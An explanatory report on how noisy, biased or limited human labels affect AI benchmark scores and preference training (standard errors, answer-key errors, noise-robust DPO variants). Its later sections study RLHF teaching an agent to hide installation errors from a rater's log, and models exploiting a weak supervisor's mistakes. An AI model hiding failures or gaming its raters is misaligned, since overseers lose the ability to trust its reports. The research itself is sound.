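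With human labels, a developer can combine the two kinds of repetition. Suppose differences between questions contribute 0.06 to the item variance and random variation in the chatbot's answers contributes 0.04. Five labels on a single answer to each of 500 questions give the earlier standard error of 1.6 points. If the chatbot instead answers each question five times and each answer gets one label, the variance is 0.06/500 + (0.04 + 0.15)/2,500 = 0.000196, and the standard error is 1.4 points. The number of labels is the same, but averaging them now reduces the noise from both answers and raters. However, the developer no longer has several labels for any one answer.

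Whether to include item variance, the variance between questions, depends on what is being estimated. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces the US standards agency's publication AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. In the medical example, a developer who cares only about these 500 answers can drop the item variance. The standard error is then √(0.15/500) = 1.7 points with one new rater per item and 0.8 points with five, compared with 2.2 and 1.6 when item variance is included. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

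*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) estimates the parts with a generalized linear mixed model, a regression that gives each question its own difficulty and each language model its own ability. Applied to 22 language models on three benchmarks, the regression in many cases gave narrower intervals than simple averages did, though it required more assumptions. It also revealed differences that don't appear in the averages. A group of models scored about 83 percent on average on two sets of reasoning problems, one about small tables and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. The models were more consistent on each table question than on each logic question, but their results varied more between table questions. More questions would therefore improve the precision of the table score more, while more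 repetitions would do so for the logic score.

For GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the estimated difficulties were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. NIST suggests that people and language models may find different questions hard, or that the writers' labels may be inaccurate even for people. The models' results alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

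### Errors in the answer key

In the medical example, the raters' labels were the chatbot's score. On other benchmarks, the labels form an answer key, and a model scores a point if its answer matches the key. Wang's framework treats the key as a fixed part of the question. If the key is wrong for some questions, the errors contribute to the differences between questions, but the calculation doesn't show that the average score is wrong.

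Suppose a judge model decides whether answers are safe. Its verdict is correct on a share a of the items, and the key is wrong on a share e. If the two err independently, the calculation is the same as for the crowd workers, physicians and later diagnoses:

observed accuracy = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

With a = 0.9 and e = 0.1, the observed accuracy is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. The model loses 9 points on items where it was right and the key was wrong, and gains 1 point on items where both had the same wrong answer. A perfect model would score 90 percent, and random guessing would still score 50 percent.

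Adding more items doesn't correct this. With 500 items, the developer would report 82 percent with a standard error of 1.7 points. With 50,000 items, the standard error would fall to 0.17 points, but the result would still be 82 percent rather than 90.

Errors in the key also narrow the gap between models' scores, as noise in the reference did for the weather forecasts. A second model that is right 80 percent of the time would score 74 percent, so a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 8. Key errors multiply any gap by 1 − 2e. If the two models err independently of each other, the developer needs about 1.6 times as many items to detect the smaller gap with the same confidence.

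These formulas are for questions with two options. With four options, a wrong answer from the model will often differ from the key's wrong answer, so fewer wrong answers are scored as correct. If all wrong options are equally likely, the first model's observed accuracy is 81.3 percent instead of 82.

The order of the models survives only because their errors are independent of the key's. Without that assumption, the observed accuracy is

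1 − e − m + 2b

where m is the model's error rate and b is the share of items on which the model and the key are both wrong. Suppose one model is right on 90 percent of items but shares half of the key's errors, so b = 0.05. It scores 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 90 percent. A better model that is right 95 percent of the time, with independent errors, scores only 86 percent. The first model could be one that learned from the same kind of raters who wrote the key.

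If a developer knows e and the errors are independent, the formula also works in reverse: (0.82 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.9. But finding e requires better labels for at least some items.

### How many labels per item?

Suppose a developer can afford B labels in total, so N = B/K. Substituting this into the formula for new raters gives

Var(score) = (K × item variance + label variance) / B

The variance rises with K, so one label per item is best for estimating an average. With 2,500 labels, the standard error in the medical example is 1.0 point for 2,500 items with one label each, 1.6 points for 500 items with five, and 2.1 points for 250 items with ten. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that, in an experiment with real ratings, studies with one rating per item gave consistently more stable results than studies with two ratings per item on half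 as many documents.

That calculation treats items as free, which they often aren't. Someone may have to write a realistic medical case before anyone can label an answer to it. If each item costs c_item and each label costs c_label, the best number of labels per item is

K = √((label variance / item variance) × (c_item / c_label))

In the example, the ratio of the variances is 1.5. If an item costs as much as a label, K is 1.2, and in practice one label is best. If an item costs as much as 20 labels, K is 5.5, and five or six labels are equally good. One label per item would then give about 1.6 times as much variance as five or six labels on the same budget.

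An answer key complicates matters, because more raters per item make the key more accurate. Suppose a developer has 1,800 labels to compare the two models that are right on 90 and 80 percent of items. Each rater is right 70 percent of the time, raters err independently, and the key is the majority vote:

| Labels per item | Items | Errors in the key | Observed scores | Observed gap | Standard error of the gap | Gap divided by its standard error |
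|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800 | 30% | 66% and 62% | 4.0 points | 1.2 points | 3.3 |
| 3 | 600 | 22% | 73% and 67% | 5.7 points | 2.1 points | 2.7 |
| 9 | 200 | 10% | 82% and 74% | 8.0 points | 3.6 points | 2.3 |

The single labels produce the worst scores (66 percent for a model that is right 90 percent of the time) but the clearest evidence of which model is better. A developer should therefore prefer more items for ranking models and a better key for reporting a model's accuracy. The ranking is reliable only if the errors in the key favour neither model.

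If the target is the distribution of opinions, using one label per item can produce the wrong ranking of judge models. Suppose 60 percent of the population would call each answer safe. One model correctly assigns a 60 percent probability to "safe", and another assigns 100 percent. The developer measures how far each model's probability is from the share of raters who say "safe". With one rater per item, that share is always 0 or 100 percent. The correct model is off by 40 points when the rater says "safe" and by 60 when she doesn't, or 48 on average. The overconfident model is off by 0 or 100, or 40 on average, so it ranks first however many items the developer adds. With five raters per item, the average error is 17 points for the correct model and 40 for the overconfident one.

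### A simulation of the trade-off

In *Forest vs Tree* (2025), Pandita, Korn and colleagues at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology use a simulator to study the same choice. They compare labelling many items a few times (the forest) with labelling a few items many times (the tree). They fit a statistical distribution to the labels in a real dataset and use it to simulate a panel of raters and two models. Model A's outputs follow the same distribution as the raters' labels, and model B's follow a slightly distorted version, so A is better by construction.

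They then score both models against the panel and calculate a p-value, which is how often a difference this large would arise if the models were equally good. They repeat this for budgets of 100 to 50,000 labels, with up to 500 labels per item. The design with the lowest p-value is best because it detects A's advantage most reliably.

The datasets cover toxic comments on social media, the safety of chatbot conversations (DICES), offensive language as judged in 21 countries (D3code), and tweets about jobs. The table shows the smallest budget that gave a p-value of 0.05 or less, followed by the number of labels per item that worked best at that budget:

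| Dataset | Possible labels | Score against the majority | Score against the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2 | 2,500 labels, 1 per item | 1,000 labels, 120 per item |
| DICES | 3 | 1,000 labels, 1 per item | 500 labels, 80 per item |
| D3code | 2 | 2,500 labels, 2 per item | 1,000 labels, 140 per item |
| Job tweets, point of view | 5 | 250 labels, 1 per item | 250 labels, 40 per item |
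| Job tweets, job changes | 12 | 500 labels, 100 per item | 250 labels, 240 per item |

For the majority label, one or two labels per item worked best on four of the five tasks. The exception has 12 possible labels, so a few raters may not produce a clear winner. A poor choice of how many labels to collect per item can make a model comparison much less reliable. In one set of simulations with 2,500 labels on toxic comments, model A had the higher accuracy 86 percent of the time with one label per item, 65 percent with ten, and 41 percent with 100. At 100 labels per item, the labels cover only 25 comments, so the two models presumably often tied.

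For a score against the label distribution, the best number of labels per item was at least 40 on every task. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) concludes that the usual one to five raters are often not enough and that developers often need more than ten. It adds that about 1,000 labels can be enough if the developer divides them well, and that more items are generally the better choice for a score against the majority.

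The general point is sound, because a few labels can't show how opinions on an item divide, but the specific numbers are much less certain. A budget of 1,000 labels with 120 per item covers only eight comments, and 250 labels with 240 per item cover a single tweet. A developer can't judge from one tweet how a real model handles tweets in general. One tweet may be enough in the simulation because model B's fault affects its outputs broadly, whereas a real model might fail only on sarcasm or on one dialect. The job dataset also has only five real labels per tweet, so all 240 labels in a panel are drawn from the fitted distribution.

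The recommendation also depends on using p-values. When Pandita and colleagues looked for the narrowest confidence intervals instead, ten or fewer labels per item usually worked best, even for the distribution score. They tested only one way of making model B worse and did not collect new labels to check the results, which they say was beyond their budget.

A companion study, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2026), examined several of the few test sets that publish multiple labels for each item and found that even these have too few labels.

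The simulator in *Forest vs Tree* also treats labels on different items as independent, as if every label came from a new rater. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) dropped this assumption by resampling real labels from datasets that record who gave each one, so that a lenient rater stays lenient across items. On DICES, where 123 raters labelled all 350 conversations, this raised the p-value for accuracy from 0.019 to 0.045 with a budget of 5,000 labels.

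The effect was larger for the toxic comments, which the original raters had labelled in batches of 20. When the researchers kept the batches and their raters together, the smallest sufficient number of labels rose from 500 to 2,500 for accuracy and three other measures, and from 500 to 1,000 for three more. A developer who plans such a study with the formula for new raters could therefore end up buying only a fifth of the labels the study needs.

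## What does a model learn from noisy preference labels?

A preference dataset doesn't mark which choices were slips. The share of choices each response receives determines the gaps between a reward model's scores, so noise changes both what the model learns and how certain a developer can be about it.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the split in votes between two answers measures the gap between their scores. Suppose that when two answers about headaches are otherwise similar, one with a clear safety warning beats one without it in 90 percent of comparisons, and one with a kinder tone wins 60 percent. The gaps are ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 for the warning and ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 for the tone. If the two effects add up, a cold answer with the warning scores 1.79 higher than a kind answer without it, and about 86 percent of raters should prefer it.

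If the developer treats every minority vote as an error and keeps only the majority's choice, the warning and the kind tone both win every comparison. No finite gap produces a probability of 100 percent, so both gaps grow until something else in the training stops them. The labels no longer show that the warning matters more than the tone.

Developers can also ask raters how strong their preference is. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that reward models trained on such graded labels make far fewer confident mistakes and give less extreme predictions when a preference is subtle.

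### What random flips do to a reward gap

Some minority votes really are slips. The simplest model of them supposes that raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula and that chance then reverses a fraction e of the labels. If p is the probability that a rater chooses A, the share of labels for A is

(1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p) = (1 − 2e) × p + e

With p = 0.9 and e = 0.2, this is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.74. The implied gap falls from 2.20 to ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05, but A still has the higher score, as it would for any e below 0.5. Larger gaps shrink more:

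| True probability of choosing A | True gap | Share of labels for A with 20% flips | Implied gap | Part of the gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 | 59% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 | 48% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79% | 1.35 | 29% |

This can distort trade-offs even though every comparison keeps its direction. If effects add up, outweighing one of the largest advantages takes 12 of the smallest under the true gaps, but only six under the implied gaps. A few pleasant touches could then make up for a dangerous omission more easily than the raters intended.

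*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on Anthropic's HH dataset after swapping up to half of the labels at random. For DeBERTa, a small model, swapping 16.3 percent of the labels halved the average reward gap between chosen and rejected answers. For the larger Gemma-2-2B, it took 32.6 percent. Accuracy, the share of pairs ranked correctly, did not fall in step with the gap, so a developer who monitors only accuracy may not notice the loss. By the formula above, the gap halves at 19 percent for p = 0.9 and at no more than 25 percent for any p, so Gemma's figure must also depend on how the model was fitted.

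Swapping half of the labels removed all their information about quality, but the scores were still not random. Their correlation with answer length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39.

### Telling flips from disagreement

Suppose 74 percent of a very large panel prefers A to B. This result fits p = 0.9 with e = 0.2, p = 0.8 with e = 0.1, and p = 0.74 with no flips equally well. More labels on the same pair would only make the 74 percent estimate more precise.

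A developer could estimate e by mixing in pairs in which one answer is plainly broken, e.g. because it replies to a different question. If raters pick the broken answer 20 percent of the time, e is 0.2, and p for the original pair is (0.74 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.9. This calculation assumes that raters make mistakes as often on difficult pairs as on obvious ones, which may well be false.

If the Bradley-Terry formula is right, consistency across pairs can also show whether there are flips, because the gaps add up. Suppose A beats B in 74 percent of the labels, and B beats C in 74 percent. Without flips, the two gaps of 1.05 add up to 2.09, and A should beat C in 89 percent of the labels. If e is 0.2, both true gaps are 2.20, and A should beat C in 99 percent of the original choices but only 79 percent of the labels.

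But the same three shares would appear if nobody made a slip and a fifth of the raters held exactly the opposite views. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs to know who gave each label. Raters with opposite views would consistently disagree with the others, while random flips would be spread across all raters.

Even a developer who knows p and e can only estimate how likely a particular label is to be a flip. With p = 0.9 and e = 0.2, reversed votes for A make up 0.9 × 0.2 = 18 percent of all labels, and genuine votes for B make up 0.1 × 0.8 = 8 percent. So 69 percent of the labels for B are flips. With the same e, that share is 96 percent for p = 0.99 and 27 percent for p = 0.6. Similarly, in simulations in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the paper's method detected nearly all flips on clear-cut pairs, but no method could undo flips on close calls.

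### A loss that corrects for flips

Much of the work on noisy preferences uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. DPO defines an answer's reward as the change in its log-probability since the start of training, multiplied by a constant. It trains the model to maximise the probability of the recorded choices under the Bradley-Terry formula.

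DPO's loss on a label y, L(y), is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to that label. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, replace it with

corrected loss = ((1 − e) × L(y) − e × L(not y)) / (1 − 2e)

where "not y" is the opposite label. Suppose a rater chose A and the model gives A a probability of 90 percent, so that L(A) = 0.105 and L(B) = 2.303. With e = 0.2, the corrected loss is −0.627 if the dataset records A and 3.035 if it records B. The average is 0.8 × (−0.627) + 0.2 × 3.035 = 0.105, which is exactly the loss on the rater's real choice.

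The correction removes the effect of the flips on average but preserves the raters' own disagreement. In the example with 74 percent of labels for A, it moves the model's target back to 90 percent rather than to 100. An older remedy, label smoothing, adds e × L(not y) instead of subtracting it. This makes the model less confident and moves its target from 74 to 64 percent, further from the true 90 percent.

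The developer has to supply e, and a wrong value can do harm. The target is (0.74 − e) / (1 − 2e), which is 80 percent if the developer assumes e = 0.1 but an impossible 110 percent at e = 0.3, where the gap grows without limit. Chowdhury and colleagues treat e as known in their proofs and tune it by cross-validation in practice. They show that the correction requires roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels as clean data would, or 2.8 times as many at e = 0.2 and 25 times at e = 0.4.

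In one test, GPT-2 wrote film reviews and a sentiment model scored how positive they were. With 40 percent of the preference labels reversed, the average score after training with ordinary DPO was 0.88. Training with the corrected loss raised it to 0.99, the same as with clean labels.

Later results on real preference data are less favourable. In *Latent Collective Preference Optimization*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B without adding any label flips. Using a judge model, they measured its length-adjusted win rate against a reference model, which was 40.8 percent after ordinary DPO and 37.3 percent after training with the corrected loss.

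### Estimating the flips during training

Cao and colleagues estimate the noise while the model trains. They assume that each pair has a hidden collective preference, and they define a rater's reliability as the probability that she reports it correctly. An EM algorithm estimates these reliabilities along with the correct labels, as in the Dawid-Skene model. If the model gives A a 90 percent chance of being preferred and a rater with a reliability of 0.8 chooses B, her label has a 31 percent chance of being correct. Training then counts it as 31 percent of a vote for B and 69 percent for A.

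The paper proves that the estimated reliabilities converge to the true ones if the model's preference probabilities are already correct. This is a strong condition, because training is supposed to find those probabilities. The paper acknowledges that a badly misaligned model could classify good labels as errors.

The method, called RE-PO in the current version of the work, raised the win rate of DPO from 28.5 to 35.5 percent for Mistral 7B and from 40.8 to 44.1 percent for Llama 3 8B. The datasets behind these results don't identify the raters, so all labels shared a single reliability. On MultiPref, which has 227 identified human raters, the gains were 3.0 and 4.4 points. The widely quoted seven-point gain for Mistral depends on starting the reliability at 0.9; starting it at 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99 gave gains of 2.4 to 2.9 points.

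In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) object that earlier methods need clean validation data to tune e. Their method, Hölder-DPO, reduces the influence of labels to which the model assigns low probability. In the standard setting, it multiplies a label's influence on the model by the square of the label's probability, so a label with probability 0.9 keeps 81 percent of its influence and one with probability 0.1 keeps 1 percent. The method then estimates e from the probabilities of all the labels and flags the least probable ones as mistakes.

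This assumes that a flipped label is almost impossible under the correct model. That is reasonable when p is close to 1, but with p = 0.6, two-fifths of honest votes go against the majority, and the method may mistake them for flips. The estimate of e can also be too low when the assumption holds. In a test with film reviews, it was accurate up to 20 percent flips and then levelled off. With 40 percent flips, the standard setting gave 24 percent. Another setting gave 41 percent, but a developer wouldn't have known to choose it without knowing the true rate.

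The method estimated that 25 percent of the original HH labels were flipped. Many of the removed pairs that Fujisawa and colleagues inspected involved harmful requests for which both answers gave the information. The labels on these pairs may be close to random, as with the similar pairs that Yeh and colleagues found, but a random label isn't necessarily the reverse of a correct preference. Removing the flagged pairs still improved the trained models' answers, as judged by GPT-4.

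Flips may also be more common on some pairs than on others, which can do more damage than the same number spread evenly. If e is 0.6 on a third of the pairs and zero on the rest, the overall rate is still 20 percent. But on the affected pairs, a true probability of 90 percent becomes 42 percent, so the worse answer wins. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, therefore give each pair its own flip rate. Their flipping-aware loss is

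−log((1 − e_x) × p + e_x × (1 − p))

where e_x is the flip rate for pair x. A small regression model predicts e_x from the lengths of the answers, how predictable their text is and how far apart their rewards are.

They tested the method by reversing labels on pairs selected by a similar regression model. With 40 percent of the labels reversed on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI feedback, Llama 3.1 8B ranked 79 percent of test pairs correctly with the flipping-aware loss and 65 percent with ordinary DPO. For the much smaller Pythia-1B, the figures were 71 and 52 percent. With Chowdhury and colleagues' correction, which assumes that every label is equally likely to be flipped, Pythia-1B ranked 48 percent correctly, slightly worse than guessing.

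The simulated flips suit the method because they follow the kind of pattern it is designed to detect. Without added flips, its accuracy on UltraFeedback was still about five points above DPO's for Pythia-1B, but the two had nearly the same win rate (66.9 and 67.0 percent). We also can't tell from the labels whether raters make more mistakes on long answers or judge them by different criteria. The method would probably treat both as flips.

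### Where the "clean" labels came from

To count how many flips a method finds, researchers need labels that they can treat as correct. In most of these tests, a model supplied them:

| Test | Source of the "clean" labels | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Chowdhury and colleagues, film reviews | Sentiment model | Scores from the same sentiment model |
| Fujisawa and colleagues, chatbot answers | Dataset whose preferred answers come from GPT-4 | GPT-4's preferences |
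| Cao and colleagues, rater reliability | GPT-4o | Match between estimated and simulated reliability |
| Xu and colleagues, UltraFeedback | AI feedback, without the closest pairs | Accuracy on AI labels, and win rates from DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4o |

These tests leave out much of what makes human labels difficult. In the film-review test, the better-scoring review always receives the clean label, and the researchers dropped pairs with nearly equal scores, so every vote against the majority must be a flipped label. Treating such votes as errors works well there but may work less well on the headache answers.

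Another weakness of the chatbot test is that one answer in nearly every pair comes from GPT-4, so a model may learn to recognise GPT-4's style instead of quality. On the test's dataset, a version of HH called Golden HH, Xu and colleagues found that even ordinary DPO ranked 99 percent of pairs correctly when no labels were flipped. The near-perfect detection of flips that Fujisawa and colleagues report on the same dataset may therefore be a poor guide to how the method would do on ordinary preference data.

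Labels that nobody has deliberately reversed may also be wrong. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates the probability that each pair's label is flipped. After researchers reversed 20 percent of the labels, the average estimate was 47 percent for the reversed pairs and 20 percent for the others. On 8,000 supposedly clean pairs, an independent reward model disagreed with 22.9 percent of the labels. Some unreversed labels to which the method gave a high flip probability could therefore be real mistakes, but the reward model could equally be wrong.

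### Pooling raters who want different things

All these corrections are meant to recover a single preference behind the noise. When raters have different criteria, there may be no such preference, and the reward model has to combine their views somehow. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the labels but is missing from the model's input, including the rater's identity, instructions and momentary lapses.

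With unlimited data and equally frequent comparisons of every pair of answers, a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on noisy preference labels provably ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by its average share of wins against the others. Only the direction of each preference counts, so a rater who slightly prefers an answer has as much influence as one who badly needs it.

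Their example is a chatbot for college applicants. Wealthier students slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families, while poorer students benefit greatly from the information. Suppose 60 percent of the raters are wealthier and 40 percent are poorer, and each rater always picks the answer that is worth more to her:

| Answer | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average value | Average share of wins against the other two |
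|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay tips | 6 | 0 | 3.6 | 60% |
| Grant information | 5 | 10 | 7.0 | 70% |
| Campus trivia | 4 | 1 | 2.8 | 20% |

If the dataset contains only the first two answers, the essay tips win 60 percent of the comparisons, and the reward model scores them higher. The majority's mild preference outweighs the minority's strong one, although the grant information has nearly twice the average value. Adding the campus trivia reverses the model's ranking, because everyone prefers the grant information to the trivia, while the minority ranks the essay tips last. The fitted model then predicts that 58 percent of raters prefer the grant information to the essay tips, when only 40 percent do. So the ranking of two answers can depend on which other answers the developer included.

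Raters could also exploit this rule. If the majority falsely claimed to prefer the trivia to the grant information, the grant information's average share of wins would drop to 40 percent, and the essay tips would come first again.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value if hidden context acts like independent noise with the same distribution for every answer. But in general, no method can recover the average values from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. A developer could recover them from ratings of how much each answer is worth, if all raters used the scale in the same way. A developer may not want the average, though, because it gives more influence to people with extreme views.

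Methods that estimate each rater's reliability could make the minority's position worse. In the first comparison, the poorer students disagree with the majority every time, so a method that estimates a single collective preference may give them a low reliability and count their votes partly as votes for the essay tips. Cao and colleagues accept that legitimate disagreement is equivalent to noise for an algorithm with this aim. On MultiPref, their method gave low reliabilities to a minority of raters, who may have been careless or had different tastes.

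The HH dataset has a known hidden context, because raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together. They tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to draw harmful answers from a chatbot. The model trained on helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52 percent of the prompts, compared with 4 percent for the model trained on harmlessness labels and 25 percent for the combined model.

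They also trained models that predict a range of values for each answer instead of a single score. In one version, differences between answers accounted for 89 percent of the variance in these values on the helpfulness data and 77 percent on the harmlessness data, but only 53 percent on the combined data. Scoring each answer by the low end of its range cut the rate of harmful choices to 13–20 percent, depending on the version, and reduced accuracy on helpfulness by about two points compared with the ordinary combined model. A wide range shows that something missing from the input affects the labels, but not whether the cause is different instructions, different tastes or carelessness.

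## What if the raters share the same error?

A developer can tell from disagreement between raters that something besides quality is affecting the labels, but gets no such warning when all the raters make the same mistake.

Suppose raters score the medical soundness of an answer from 0 to 100. Its actual soundness is 50, but the answer sounds confident, and this adds 10 points to every rater's score. Call this shared bias b. Individual errors come on top of it, with a standard deviation s of 20 points. (The "true score" of classical test theory would be 60 here, because it includes errors that all raters share.) With K raters,

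mean rating = actual soundness + b + average of the K individual errors

reported standard error = s / √K

typical error of the mean = √(b² + s²/K)

| Raters | Reported standard error | Typical error of the mean | How often the 95% interval contains the actual soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 22.4 | 92% |
| 10 | 6.3 | 11.8 | 65% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10.2 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 10.0 | Practically never |

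As the number of raters K grows, the error of the mean tends to the shared bias b, while the reported standard error tends to zero. The standard error is based on the spread between raters, which a bias they all share doesn't affect.

A bias that added 10 points to every answer would do little harm in training, because it would cancel out when answers are compared. But a bias towards confident-sounding answers raises some ratings more than others, and training favours highly rated answers. Suppose a developer generates 100 answers, has enough raters score each one that individual errors average out, and keeps the answer with the highest score. Soundness and shared bias vary independently between answers, each with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the bias averages zero. The top answer will typically score about 35 points above the average, and half of that will be bias. A check on a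 random sample of answers would have found no bias on average.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) makes a similar argument about AI agents that do safety research. If developers train the agents to win human approval, the mistakes that remain will mostly be ones that human reviewers are unlikely to catch. The paper also warns that studies with the same assumptions and methods can be wrong together, much as judge models with similar training can.

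### A quality that can be known in principle

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists "systematic human error" among its research priorities. AISI's *Cognitive Science* gives possible causes, including limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. AISI describes the problem as how to train a model to produce good outputs when the people judging them have these limitations and know less about the task than the model does.

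AISI assumes that each output has a quality that is knowable in theory, even if nobody can see it right away. For example, its consequences may turn out to be clearly good or bad. Because b is the distance between the average rating and the correct one, it is undefined without an assumption like this. Like the assumption of a single true label, AISI's assumption suits medical facts better than tone.

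AISI proposes studying remedies that include pooling raters, weighting their labels by confidence, letting them discuss, and giving them more time. Pooling can't remove b, and weighting by confidence helps only if the raters who make the error are less confident than the others. Other proposals would give raters information they lack, for instance by letting them question the model or watch one copy of it look for flaws in another copy's argument. These seem more promising against a shared error, but AISI presents them as open questions.

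### Raters who see only part of the work

An AI agent that operates a computer does much of its work out of the rater's sight. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what RLHF teaches an agent in this situation. It assumes that the rater forms a belief about what she can't see and prefers whichever result has the higher expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF then trains the agent to maximise how good its work looks to her.

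In their simplest example, an agent installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs those drivers. The rater sees only a log, and the agent can add a short instruction that keeps error messages out of it. A failed CUDA installation then looks exactly as if the agent had stopped after installing the drivers.

Installing the drivers adds 1 point and installing CUDA adds another 10. A visible failure subtracts 5 points and a hidden one subtracts 6, because the rater would object if she knew about the hiding. Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds half the time, and a rater who sees only the drivers in the log thinks there is a 50 percent chance of a hidden failure. She would value that log at −2, the average of 1 (the agent stopped after the drivers) and −5 (it hid a failure).

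| What the agent does | Actual average value | Average value in the rater's eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Installs CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Training therefore teaches the agent to hide errors. A second rater with the same log and belief would make the same choice, so hiring more raters would not help. Hiding errors would stop benefiting the agent only if the rater thought a hidden failure was at least 83 percent likely.

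More suspicion creates a different problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10 percent of the time, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers. Stopping is worth 1, but it leaves a silent log, and a rater who is 90 percent sure that a silent log means a hidden failure values that log at −4.4. She therefore prefers an attempt with full logging, which is worth −2.5 on average. The agent learns to attempt an installation that usually fails, because the rater mistakes stopping for a hidden failure.

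Lang and colleagues call the hiding "deceptive inflation" and the display that hurts performance "overjustification". They prove that when the behaviour that looks best isn't actually best, the trained agent must show at least one of the two. The proof assumes that a given state of the computer always produces the same log, and that the rater doesn't know how the agent usually behaves. A rater who knew this exactly and reasoned perfectly would give correct feedback on average.

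Lang and colleagues tried to correct for the rater's limited view by telling the learning algorithm exactly what a simulated rater believed. Ordinary training missed the best behaviour in all four test cases. The corrected version found it in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the agent still hid errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent has suppressed error messages, so a developer can't tell from the rater's choices how much she values each case separately. With real raters, the developer would also have to estimate their beliefs.

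### Raters with no settled preference

Raters may also give an answer when they have no opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* takes this concern from survey research. Philip Converse reported in 1964 that on several political issues, people's answers at different times were only weakly related. Researchers call answers given without an opinion non-attitudes. In other cases, people form a preference on the spot, based on whatever the question brings to mind.

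In PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbots' replies, the paper finds 44 cases where one person gave identical replies from the same model scores at least 15 points apart. It classifies 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. No view about greetings seems likely to explain this, although the same reply might deserve different scores at different points in a conversation.

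If such answers were random, they would average out as label noise. They become a shared error when something pushes many of them in the same direction. The paper argues that this happens in PluriHarms, where 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts on a scale from 0 to 100.

To measure inconsistency there, three language models first sorted the prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm. For each rater and theme with at least five rated prompts, the paper then calculates

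inconsistency = variance of her ratings within the theme / variance expected for a random set of the prompts she rated

The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher, on average, than the other half. If the more consistent raters' ratings are correct, the average across the whole pool is about 6.6 points too low, and adding more raters from the same pool wouldn't change that.

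The paper reports that filtering out the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts. The calculation behind this figure is unclear. The appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and counted a rating above 50 as a vote for "harmful". Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters, rather than from all of them, changed the majority label for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11.

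It is also unclear whether the filtered labels are better. The measure doesn't compare two ratings of the same prompt, so a careful rater can score badly on it. Suppose one rater gives five prompts about self-harm ratings of 10, 20, 50, 80 and 90, because some ask how to recognise the signs and others ask for methods. Another rater reacts to the topic and gives all five an 80, which yields an inconsistency of zero. Removing raters like the first would raise the average harm rating and reverse some majorities, but it would make the labels worse. The paper leaves open whether filtering improves reward models.

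It also recommends a more direct check, showing raters 5 to 8 percent of their items twice, with at least 20 other items in between. On a task with 10,000 labels at $0.50 each, repeating 5 percent would add $250 to a cost of $5,000. The repeats would reveal raters who answer at random, but not a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", because her answers would be consistent.

### Tasks that exceed the raters

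Raters may see everything and have firm views, and still be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one. Researchers can't easily study this on tasks that are too hard for everyone, because the researchers wouldn't know the right answers either. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) therefore used tasks with known answers and weak supervisors. In most of its experiments, a small language model supervised a larger one on school maths problems, database queries or general instructions.

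The small model first wrote example answers, and the larger model learned to imitate them. The larger model became more accurate than the small one, but less accurate than the same model trained on correct examples. The small model then compared pairs of the larger model's answers, and the larger model trained on these preferences with DPO. This second stage helped little or not at all, and sometimes made the model worse. When Ye and colleagues replaced the small model's preferences with ones based on the known answers, DPO did improve the larger model's results on maths problems.

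They attribute the failure to a setting in DPO that penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. A weak penalty let the model learn to exploit the supervisor's mistakes, while a strong one kept it too close to its starting point to unlearn the errors it had copied from the examples.

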